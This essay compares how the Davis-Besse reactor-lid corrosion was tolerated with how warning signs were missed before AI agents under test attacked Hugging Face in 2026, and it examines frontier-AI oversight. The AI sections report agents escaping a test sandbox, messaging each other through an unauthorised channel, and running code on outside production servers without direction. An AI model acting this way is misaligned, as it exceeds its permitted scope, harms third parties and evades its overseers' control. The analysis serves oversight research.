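# Why nuclear regulators and operators tolerated warning signs, and which of the same mechanisms would recur in the oversight of frontier AI

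## Two warnings and the people who had to read them

Warning tolerance means that the people who run or regulate a hazardous technology see evidence of a serious fault and carry on as before. Such evidence is a warning sign, an observation that, read correctly, would have shown the fault before it did its worst harm. Some records of warning tolerance in nuclear power are unusually full because investigators reviewed the industry's worst episodes year by year. Since the summer of 2026 there has also been a well-documented case among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

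In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, discovered that acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser or a command line. In both cases, people whose job included watching for problems had already seen some of them.

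The definition relies heavily on the phrase "read correctly", which is a judgment made in hindsight. The operator of a US plant typically writes several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review of Davis-Besse by GAO, the audit office of Congress. If every report stopped the reactor, no reactor would run. So the fact that somebody saw a stain or an odd log entry proves little. The question is why the people who saw it, and the people they told, classed it as harmless.

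### Who oversees a US reactor

The company that runs a US nuclear plant, called the licensee, is primarily responsible for running it safely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, writes the rules, grants the licences and inspects the plants. Each licence includes technical specifications, which are binding operating limits for that plant, such as the largest leak allowed. These limits derive from the plant's design basis, the set of conditions and accidents that the licensee must show the plant can withstand.

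At the time of GAO's review, NRC had about 2,900 employees and oversaw 104 reactors at 65 sites. It keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant and sends others from its regional offices and headquarters. Inspectors cannot look at everything, so NRC focuses on the equipment and activities that matter most for public safety and gives the rest little attention, an approach it calls "risk-informed". It depends for much of its information on licensees, who must by law make what they give it complete and accurate.

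When inspectors find a violation, NRC grades it by how much it reduces the plant's margin of safety. Minor findings may bring no formal action. For serious ones, NRC can issue an order that changes, suspends or revokes the licence, and in 2004 it could also fine a licensee up to $120,000 per violation per day. GAO counted one order to shut an operating plant in the agency's 28 years, issued in 1987 after NRC found control-room staff asleep on duty at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

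When a problem at one plant may exist at others, the NRC writes to all of them. Its more urgent letters, called bulletins, require licensees to reply but not to do anything else. A bulletin issued in August 2001 led indirectly to the discovery of the hole at Davis-Besse.

### The hole in the reactor lid

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant is on Lake Erie, about 20 miles east of Toledo. In 2002, FirstEnergy owned and ran it. In a reactor of its type, water under high pressure carries heat away from the radioactive core, and a steel vessel holds both. The vessel's lid, called the vessel head, weighed 80 tons and was 18 feet across. Sixty-nine vertical tubes called nozzles passed through it, with the control rods inside them. The water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction.

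Nozzles made of the alloy used at Davis-Besse tend to crack with age. Water that escapes through a crack usually flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals of boric acid, which do not corrode the steel. Under some conditions the water stays liquid, and the acid in it corrodes carbon steel quickly. According to GAO, NRC and the industry had known for about three decades that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and plant operators had been reporting leaks in nozzles of this alloy since 1986. The new finding came in the spring of 2001, when the licensee of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around its nozzles, which could make a nozzle snap off. NRC then issued a bulletin asking the licensees of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. Davis-Besse shut down for its inspection on 16 February 2002, after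 a negotiated delay.

The crew found the hole by accident while examining nozzles and repairing the cracked ones. On 5 March a machine working on nozzle 3 unexpectedly turned 15 degrees. The workers removed it and saw that the nozzle had tilted and was resting against its neighbour, which meant that some of the steel around it was gone (inspection team's report, NRC 2002). They then cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the top of the head. NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* gives 7 March as the date they saw the cavity underneath.

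The hole was about the size of a pineapple. It ran 5 to 7 inches downhill from the nozzle, measured 4 to 5 inches across, and went through the full 6.63 inches of structural steel. Only a stainless steel liner, between 0.24 and 0.38 inches thick, still held back the reactor's water there, and it had bulged upward into the hole by roughly an eighth of an inch. Its designers had meant it to resist corrosion and had not counted on it to hold pressure. If the liner had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

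NRC's inspection team concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. In May 2004 the agency released a preliminary estimate that the head, in its condition at shutdown, could have held for another 2 to 13 months, much less than those four years. NRC cautioned that the figures were uncertain because the liner had a complex network of cracks and nobody knew much about how fast the cracks or the corrosion grew.

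Corrosion products had collected on the fins of the air coolers inside the containment building and on the filters of its radiation monitors, and had come out of the inspection openings around the head. The plant's staff cleaned up the deposits without tracing their source. NRC's team listed these signs as opportunities FirstEnergy had missed, but GAO found that NRC's own inspectors had known of some of them. The inspectors did not realise what the deposits could mean, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood.

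### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online repository where people share AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The company wanted to measure what the models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. An unreleased OpenAI research model carried out most of the attack.

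The scale is known because OpenAI let two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, read the agents' records. The groups identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages through a channel nobody had authorised, and about 700 of those went on to take part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. No person had directed them to do this. These were unauthorised actions, meaning actions outside the scope an agent's developer or user gave it.

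Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. On 16 July Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an intrusion carried out from end to end by an autonomous AI agent system. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know whose model was behind them. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about odd activity on the company's network only on 19 July. OpenAI's investigators traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, and the company said so publicly on 21 July.

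Here too, people noticed part of the problem early. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent posting messages where other agents could read them, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. A security alert on 27 June pointed to the same problem. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance of the messages. The attack came about six weeks after the first of these observations, whereas the people who saw the acid at Davis-Besse had years to work out what it meant.

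People disagree about what the July attack was a warning of. OpenAI and Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, both called it a "warning shot". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the talk of "rogue" AI. In comments that Common Dreams quoted alongside Bearman's, she argued that such language blurs the difference between autonomy and a faulty reward function, on a task that people had set and had given the system access to do. She may well be right about the cause, but that does not excuse the people who saw the signs in May. If the fault lay in how OpenAI rewarded and confined its agents, those signs were evidence of it.

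Each story contains two warnings. Deposits on the air coolers were a warning about the lid, and the cavity, which the crew found while the liner still held, was a warning about how NRC and its licensees treated deposits. Similarly, the messages in May were a warning of the July attack, and that attack may be a warning of something worse, since the same kind of failure could next reach a bank or a hospital.

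### Who oversees a frontier developer

As of early December 2026, a company needs no operating licence to train or run a frontier model in the United States. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington state, has proposed one, a federal charter modelled on the licensing of national banks. In late November it was still an outline, not a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Without a licence, there are no technical specifications. The nearest equivalent is a safety framework that each developer writes for itself, listing the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it promises if it finds them. The developer also runs the tests and decides what the results mean.

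Outside evaluators see what the developer agrees to show them. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent. But OpenAI also set the window, 7 to 13 July, which excluded the observations of late May. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant is there all year and does not need to be invited.

The federal government has so far relied mostly on promises. In late September six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies later agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*,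 2026). Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", whose announced work was to reach out to consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

Binding federal rules exist only as drafts, and the drafts differ a good deal:

- Under the AI Kill Switch Act, which two congressmen introduced two days after OpenAI owned up to the July attack, the Department of Homeland Security could order the most powerful systems to slow or shut down. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) makes clear, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The July attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.
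- A new version of the FRONTIER Act would expand the reporting of safety incidents. Its Democratic sponsor was still rewriting it at the end of November, and her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, noted.
- Anthropic, another frontier developer, has circulated a bill of its own. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer, but the department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

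Some states, including California, already have AI laws, and Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. State attorneys general can also investigate after the fact. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face attack.

Davis-Besse had a licence, binding limits, an inspector on site and a bulletin about its kind of nozzle, and the acid still got down to the liner. Stronger rules do help, since the bulletin made FirstEnergy look at all. But the rules alone do not explain why people tolerated the signs, so the lack of such rules in AI is not enough to predict that people there will do the same.

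### When a parallel counts as evidence

AI is often compared to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from one for the other, on subjects from arms races and treaties to domestic safety regulation. Critics usually reply that the two are too different, because AI is a general-purpose technology, is digital and hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz answers that a comparison can still be useful, since learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That is a fair defence of comparing remedies, but anyone claiming that a failure would recur must also show that its cause is present in both fields.

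*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, September 2026) makes a claim of that stronger kind. It examines three disasters: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019. "Normalization of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term, from her study of Challenger, for the way a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to look normal because nothing terrible has followed yet. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest. Engineers had recorded erosion in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and every safe return made the next launch easier to approve.

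Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms behind the disasters. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Prior success gives false assurance, because people take the absence of accidents as proof of safety. Structural secrecy means that the division of labour keeps safety information from the people who could act on it. At Three Mile Island, for example, operators dealt with small anomalies informally and without systematic analysis. Independent oversight erodes when regulator and company grow too close, as at Boeing, whose own employees did much of the certification work that the aviation regulator nominally oversaw. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI laboratories show all four mechanisms at once, and that a developer that defines, runs and enforces its own evaluations is in Boeing's position.

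The cases are good evidence of how the mechanisms work. They cannot show how often the mechanisms end in disaster, because every case in the sample is a disaster, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. Plenty of organisations must have had tight schedules and friendly regulators and avoided disaster. Without studying some of them, it is hard to tell whether the four mechanisms lead to catastrophe or are simply common in large engineering organisations.

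The evidence on AI has a similar weakness. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, which fits normalization but fits equally well with companies learning as they go. The paper acknowledges that "consistency is not proof" and proposes distinguishing the two by checking whether the policy revisions follow new safety findings or competitors' moves, but it leaves that check for later. It also notes that AI developers talk about these risks far more than NASA, the NRC or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but argues that awareness does not help while the organisation stays the same. That argument is plausible but so far untested.

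Davis-Besse suggests a slightly different list of mechanisms: production pressure, reliance on the operator's own evidence, reclassification of anomalies as routine, and reluctance to halt operation, training or release because of a safety concern. A claim that one of these would recur in the oversight of frontier AI should meet three conditions.

1. The same incentive, or the same gap in information, exists in AI.
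2. A documented AI case shows it at work.
3. Nothing stronger pushes the other way.

A shared incentive without an AI case is only consistent with the mechanism operating in AI. A case shows that the mechanism can operate there, though one case is little evidence of how common it is. The condition about opposing forces is the hardest to judge, because one can always point to some law, auditor or anxious board. Resident inspectors were supposed to be such a force at Davis-Besse, and they had seen the deposits. An opposing force should therefore count only where it has changed what a company did, for instance by stopping a test, delaying a release or forcing a disclosure. The external auditors that the six companies have promised to hire by the end of December cannot count yet.

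## Production pressure

A reactor earns money only while it runs, and FirstEnergy had to shut down its Davis-Besse reactor to inspect the nozzles in the lid thoroughly. An inspection would therefore certainly cost the company money, and would seem to have brought no benefit if the lid turned out to be sound. Production pressure is the effect of such costs on people's decisions. It can affect them even if no manager tells anyone to ignore a danger. At Davis-Besse, it worked mostly through budgets and schedules.

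### The openings and the restart date

A platform called the service structure stood over the reactor's lid, with a layer of insulation inside it. Staff had to look at the nozzles through 18 openings low in its sides, each 5 inches by 7, and could inspect and clean only what they could reach through them. FirstEnergy could have modified the structure to make the nozzles easier to inspect, but GAO found that it put the work off for more than a decade, primarily because of cost.

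The crew also had too little time. They could reach the lid during refuelling outages, when the plant was already shut down, but according to GAO, the restart schedule limited their work so much that they could not remove all the boric acid. The remaining deposits hid the steel underneath and looked harmless. GAO's consultants explained that a dry, non-corrosive crust can cover wet, highly corrosive acid lying against the metal, and they thought this had evidently happened here.

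After the hole was discovered, NRC found other signs that FirstEnergy had put production first. The company had routinely restarted the plant with leaking valves and leaking control rod mechanisms, and its managers had been willing to tolerate degraded equipment. Staff did not always enter problems into the plant's system for correcting them, because the person who identified an equipment problem often had to resolve it too.

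These conclusions should be read with caution because NRC drew them after the hole was discovered, and a plant with a sound lid might have shown several of the same signs. GAO did not evaluate FirstEnergy's conduct itself, because NRC's investigators and the Justice Department were still looking into it. The deferred modification is better evidence than the rest because the company kept postponing it for years before anyone knew about the hole.

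By March 2004, when NRC allowed Davis-Besse to restart, the shutdown and the preparations for restart had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The managers who deferred the platform modification had weighed a certain expense against a small chance of a much larger one. Suppose, for illustration, that the modification would have cost $6.4 million. Skipping it would then have made financial sense as long as the chance of such a shutdown was below 1 in 100. Deferring it for a single year is even easier to defend, because the company takes on only that year's risk and can make the same calculation again the next year.

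The weak point in that calculation is the probability estimate. FirstEnergy believed that its lid was safe, and the best way to test that belief was the kind of inspection that the modification would have made easier. By saving money on inspection, the company kept its estimate of the danger low, and the lack of bad news then became a reason to keep saving.

In France, by contrast, the wish to save money led operators to fix the fault. According to GAO, French rules required them to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles at every refuelling outage, and more often once they found any indication of cracking. Repeated inspections were so expensive that operators replaced the affected lids instead. So how a company under financial pressure treats a fault depends a good deal on whether the rules make it cheaper to fix or to leave alone.

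### Whether cost moved the regulator

The August 2001 bulletin set a target date of 31 December for inspections. The licensees of all the reactors NRC considered highly susceptible to cracking sent plans to meet it, except those of Davis-Besse and one reactor at the D.C. Cook plant. The others presumably did not want to shut down either. FirstEnergy, which operated Davis-Besse, proposed to inspect in April 2002, during a refuelling shutdown already scheduled to begin on 31 March, to avoid a separate stop. NRC drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February.

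NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, investigated that settlement. His report of 30 December 2002 concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He did not treat the staff's consideration of cost as improper. One of NRC's official performance goals was to reduce unnecessary regulatory burden on licensees, and he found the decision consistent with that goal. But he objected that the decision conflicted with the purpose of the bulletin, which was to get the plants most at risk inspected promptly.

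The Commission, the five people who head the agency, replied nine days later. NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003) contains their letter and a point-by-point rebuttal. They accepted one of the Inspector General's five findings in part and called the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". They argued that NRC considers a licensee's financial burden only after it has satisfied itself about safety. The expert staff, they wrote, had agreed unanimously that no significant safety concern prevented the plant from running until 16 February. They added that the bulletin had allowed licensees to argue for a later date, and that when the crew examined the nozzles, the cracks were of the size and type the staff had predicted. Nobody on the staff had known about the corrosion, they said, so holding it against the staff was "Monday-morning quarterbacking".

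GAO later searched NRC's records and found nothing to support or refute the Commission's denial. NRC's guidance required the staff to document their deliberations, but they kept no record of several key meetings, including the one at which they decided to let the plant run past December. The Commission had already conceded that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner. Without those records, the question of motive probably can't be settled now.

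The staff's agreement was probably narrower than the Commission's letter suggests. One official told GAO that he had favoured an order to shut the plant by the end of December, because the data on cracking were too limited to show that a nozzle was unlikely to break off. GAO also reports that some staff were concerned about letting the plant keep running, although none of them told managers that the cracking was likely bad enough to eject a nozzle. They could have been unable to say that a nozzle would probably fail without being satisfied that the plant was safe.

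The Inspector General's sentence about financial impact covers both FirstEnergy's request and the staff's consent to it, but the evidence about the staff's motive is much thinner than the evidence about the company's. FirstEnergy's motive is hardly in doubt, since it wanted to fit the inspection into a shutdown it had already planned. NRC's reliance on industry fees is weak evidence of a financial motive for the staff. Fees from the businesses it regulates paid for about $546 million of its $626 million budget in fiscal 2004, but an agency that charges a whole industry has little to lose when one reactor stands idle for seven weeks, and none of the five findings mentions the fees.

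Another of the Inspector General's findings better explains how cost can affect a decision even when nobody puts it ahead of safety. The staff had picked 31 December without any scientific analysis, as a practical date that gave plants five months to arrange an inspection. In the talks over Davis-Besse, they then had to explain why 31 December was any safer than 1 January. Nobody could have done so, because the risk from one more day is always tiny. One more day of electricity, however, is worth a known amount of money, so anyone who compares the two a day at a time will keep choosing the extra day.

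The bulletin had asked licensees to justify a delay, but by the autumn NRC's staff were justifying the deadline instead. The Commission saw nothing wrong with this, replying that the only issue was whether to insist on 31 December or accept a later date. The staff may well have understood their task that way, and may have carried it out honestly. But they faced this question because a licensee wanted to avoid an extra shutdown, and it was much easier for the licensee than the question of whether anyone knew the state of the lid.

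### Launch dates at OpenAI

The AI equivalent of a restart date is a launch date. The most detailed complaint about launch dates comes from David Robinson, who explained in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 why he had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, the reports on a model's capabilities and risks that the company publishes with major launches. He oversaw them for 12 frontier model launches and helped draft OpenAI's safety framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

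Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks necessary (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*).

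There is a decent case for the method, because some faults appear only when large numbers of people use a product, and a company that waited to find them all would never release anything. But it works only if each failure is small enough to survive and the company has time to learn from one before causing the next. FirstEnergy took a similar approach when it restarted a plant with known leaks and left the repairs for later, which works for a leaky valve only if nothing else is leaking.

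Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear plants and busy airports. He praised their layers of redundancy and slow planning, which keep an ordinary human error from ending in disaster (Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). This is a little generous to the nuclear industry, since Davis-Besse had those layers and its staff still ran out of time to clean the lid. He seems aware that procedures are not enough, though, since he also wrote that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" (Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*). He proposed that companies rely more on safety expertise from other fields and that, before they build much more capable systems, researchers develop the science to ensure that such models choose safely when nobody is watching (Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*).

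OpenAI answered that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also told reporters that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

Robinson was in a good position to see how launch dates affected safety work, and he is not the first to complain. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". His complaint is vaguer, and his letter was about more than AI. He was one of at least four prominent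 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI who quit publicly within about a week, according to Tech Brew (2026). Another, Zoë Hitzig, left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT. That is also commercial pressure, but it has little to do with whether anyone rushed a safety test.

People who resign in public are bound to be among the least satisfied, so their letters cannot show how common the problem is. Robinson also framed his criticism as a matter of culture, which outsiders can hardly check. The evidence from Davis-Besse is more specific, because investigators could name the job that staff left unfinished and the schedule that stopped them from finishing it. Comparable evidence for AI would be a record of a team cutting short a particular test to meet a launch date.

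### What rivals add

A utility that shuts a reactor loses money every day, but no rival takes its place during the shutdown. Davis-Besse stood idle for two years and then resumed generating electricity. An AI developer that stopped for two years could permanently lose its lead, along with the customers and researchers that lead had attracted. It also has no equivalent of a refuelling outage, when a reactor must stop anyway and an inspection adds relatively little cost. The pressure on a developer is therefore probably stronger than the pressure on FirstEnergy was, and harder to quantify.

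Some developers allow for this in their own rules. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Robinson helped draft, both contain clauses that tie the company's restraint to what its rivals do. A serious argument for these clauses is that if a careful developer stops while a careless one carries on, the dangerous system still gets built and the careful developer has less influence over what happens next. Admitting the limits of a promise is also arguably more honest than making an absolute one and dropping it under pressure.

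FirstEnergy could hardly claim that running its reactor protected Ohio from a worse one. An AI developer can make a similar claim about its models, and may sincerely believe it. This makes production pressure harder for people inside the company to recognise, because someone who wants to keep to the launch date can give the same reason for going ahead as someone who worries about safety.

The clauses also interact badly. If two developers each promise to hold back a dangerous model unless the other goes ahead, the outcome depends on what each expects of its rival. Both will hold back if they expect each other to, but both will go ahead if they expect that instead, and neither will have broken its promise. Each has to judge the other's plans from outside, when concluding that the rival will go ahead is worth a great deal of money. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for the whole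 industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has backed him. Whether or not it happens, a joint slowdown targets the right problem, because it would change what each company expects of the others.

By contrast, the technical specifications in a reactor's licence required an operator that found a leak in the pressure boundary, which includes the lid, to shut down within 36 hours, whatever other plants were doing. That makes sense because a leak at another plant does not make a reactor's own lid any stronger. Similarly, a rival's release may change how much good a developer does by waiting, but it does not show whether the developer's own model is safe.

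Governments that treat speed in AI as a national interest make it harder to oversee. The NRC's staff had an official goal of sparing licensees unnecessary burden, and that alone started a dispute over their motives. An official who wants to delay a frontier model may be accused of holding back the country, and will also be asked why it is necessary to act this month rather than next, a question the NRC staff could not answer.

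The incentive behind production pressure clearly exists in AI, and competition adds to it. The documented case is weaker because it rests on the word of people who left, though they were well placed to know. However, OpenAI did give up a launch in the week Robinson resigned. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin notes. So a company will not always stick to a launch date, at least when it knows the model has failed a test. At Davis-Besse, the pressure acted earlier, by keeping staff from getting a clear look at the lid.

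## Reliance on evidence that the operator supplies

FirstEnergy's staff could see only part of the lid, and the NRC knew the lid mostly from what the staff wrote about it. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because a licensee's engineers are in the plant every day and keep its instruments, drawings and maintenance records. A regulator would need a second set of engineers at every reactor to measure everything itself, so in practice it takes the licensee's data and checks a sample.

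Relying on evidence that the licensee supplies works badly if the licensee lies or is honestly mistaken, or if inspectors never sample the part of the plant that is failing. Davis-Besse had all three problems, and a law against lying could only help with the first.

### What NRC took on trust

Under 10 CFR 50.9, a licensee's duty to be complete and accurate extends to the records it must keep in its own files. A signed work order therefore gives NRC inspectors some reason to believe that somebody did the work.

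GAO found that NRC had also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" throughout the years when the lid was probably corroding, and that plants with this reputation got much less attention at the regional office's assessment meetings. The regional office was busy with plants that had known problems. It had no senior project engineer to spare for Davis-Besse during the refuelling outages of 1998 and 2000, which were the best chances to look at the lid. NRC as a whole cut its inspection hours by more than a third between 1995 and 2001.

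Sending inspectors to the plants with known problems is reasonable when inspectors are scarce. But inspectors who spend less time at a plant will find fewer of its problems, so the plant will keep its good reputation whether or not it deserves it.

In April 2000 NRC began grading plants by colour. Green stands for very low risk, and white, yellow and red for progressively more. The grades combine NRC's inspection findings with figures that the licensee reports, such as how often important equipment was out of service. Davis-Besse received only green grades until workers found the hole, although the corrosion had taken years. In 2003 NRC graded FirstEnergy's handling of the corrosion red, without having given the plant a white or yellow grade first.

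NRC also relied on operators' promises. In 1999 it learned that boric acid had corroded several bolts on a valve at Davis-Besse, and cited FirstEnergy for a violation. The company agreed to improve its programme for controlling this kind of corrosion. NRC's inspectors reviewed the completed and planned steps and judged them adequate. According to GAO, they never checked whether the company carried out the planned ones. The following year NRC dropped its procedure for inspecting such programmes, because inspectors had rarely found time to use it.

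In the spring of 2000 FirstEnergy issued a work order to remove the boric acid from the top of the lid. On 25 April the system engineer signed a log recording that the crew had done the work "without deviation", according to NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005). On 1 May the company closed its internal report on the deposits, stating that staff had removed them and had seen no damage underneath. In fact, staff had cleaned only part of the lid and inspected only that part. The plant restarted on 18 May.

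The NRC had two resident inspectors at Davis-Besse that spring. One of them later said that he read all such reports. He said he would have seen the plan to clean the lid and concluded that FirstEnergy would deal with it before restarting. That reasoning is understandable given how many reports he had to read, but it meant that, despite being on site, he had the same evidence about the lid as someone reading the file in Washington.

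### Five letters and a table

The August 2001 bulletin required FirstEnergy to answer in writing about the state of the lid. Over the following months, the company sent NRC five letters arguing that past inspections showed the reactor could run safely until its planned shutdown.

FirstEnergy could have found the errors in the letters by checking its own files. NRC had asked licensees to describe anything that kept them from examining the bare metal, but FirstEnergy did not mention that heavy deposits had been in the way in both 1998 and 2000. It wrote that it had inspected the lid in 1996 and identified no leakage, although staff could inspect only 50 to 60 percent of the lid, according to an internal report from that year. It also wrote that "no visible evidence of nozzle leakage was detected". That might be literally true, because staff could not have seen leakage at nozzles hidden from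 view. NRC still counted the sentence as materially inaccurate, because the company had no basis for it.

The errors in the letters also affected a risk analysis that FirstEnergy sent to NRC. The company based the analysis on a table of what past inspections had found at each nozzle, drawn up by Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for the reactor coolant system. The table contained false information. According to GAO's consultants, to calculate the chance that a nozzle would fail, the company sorted 65 of the 69 nozzles into three groups by how many of the last three refuelling outages had included an inspection of them. It put 45 in the group that staff had inspected every time. Yet the video of the inspection in 2000, which prosecutors later played in court, showed deposits blocking the camera and very few nozzles that anyone could have assessed.

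The calculation left out the four nozzles at the centre of the lid, because an engineering firm's analysis suggested that they could not develop the dangerous kind of crack. When the plant shut down, the crew found cracks right through the walls of three nozzles, all from that group, and the hole was next to one of them. The assumption was a mistake, and no court found it dishonest. But it went into the same calculation as the false table, and NRC's staff would have had trouble distinguishing one from the other by looking at the result.

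NRC made its own estimate of the risk, but the estimate was not a fully independent check on FirstEnergy's because it drew partly on the same material. NRC put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water at about 1 in 50 per year, relying in part on FirstEnergy's information. For the chance that such a loss would go on to damage the core, it used FirstEnergy's figure of about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gave an increase of about 1 in 18,500 in core damage frequency, which is the estimated chance per year that a reactor's core is damaged.

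At the end of November 2001, with NRC close to ordering a shutdown, FirstEnergy offered extra precautions. One NRC official dismissed them as "window dressing", but the staff saw real value in a promise to dedicate an operator to turning on the emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle blew out. They had good reason, because in an earlier risk study of the plant, operator error accounted for about 40% of the estimated 2.5 in 1,000 chance of core damage after an accident of this size. NRC learned only after agreeing to the delay that FirstEnergy had planned to give the job to an operator with other regular duties.

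### What the courts and NRC made of it

NRC's investigators concluded that several of the violations were wilful, and in April 2005 the agency proposed a penalty of $5.45 million, which NRC (2006) called the largest in its history. Of this, $5 million was for running the reactor with a leak in its pressure boundary. The false records and the false answers to the bulletin together drew only $230,000, because the law capped the penalty for each violation. NRC also issued orders against four people, three of them former managers, for deliberate misconduct.

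The criminal case cost the company more. In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million in exchange for a deferred prosecution, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The subsidiary admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Prosecutors set the financial penalty to reflect the revenue the company had gained by delaying the inspection.

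Juries convicted two of the three men who went on trial. In October 2007, David Geisen was found guilty on three of five counts, one of them over captions he had written for photographs of the lid. According to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008), the captions made past inspections look effective, and the photographs left out the "mountains" of boric acid that had made a proper inspection impossible. He got four months of home confinement, three years' probation and a $7,500 fine. The Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction in *USA v. David Geisen* (2010), with one judge dissenting in part. Another jury convicted Siemaszko in August 2008, and Rodney Cook, a contractor, was acquitted, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*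 (2008).

These cases show that the duty to tell the truth was enforced to some extent, but they also show its limits as a safeguard. Investigators began looking into the letters only after workers had found a hole in the lid and an NRC inspection team sent to explain it had noticed discrepancies in the letters. If the lid had been sound, probably no one would have questioned the letters.

NRC said that it must rely heavily on its licensees for complete and accurate information, and complained that GAO's draft report did not acknowledge this. In its letter to the company, NRC wrote that it would have acted immediately to shut the plant down if it had known of the leak.

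NRC depended on FirstEnergy only for direct proof that Davis-Besse was leaking. It wanted that proof before it would order a shutdown, but only the company or a shutdown could supply it. NRC's staff already believed that the reactor was very probably leaking. All six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager had agreed that a leak was likely. NRC gave the outside evidence less weight than it should have, presumably partly because of the company's letters.

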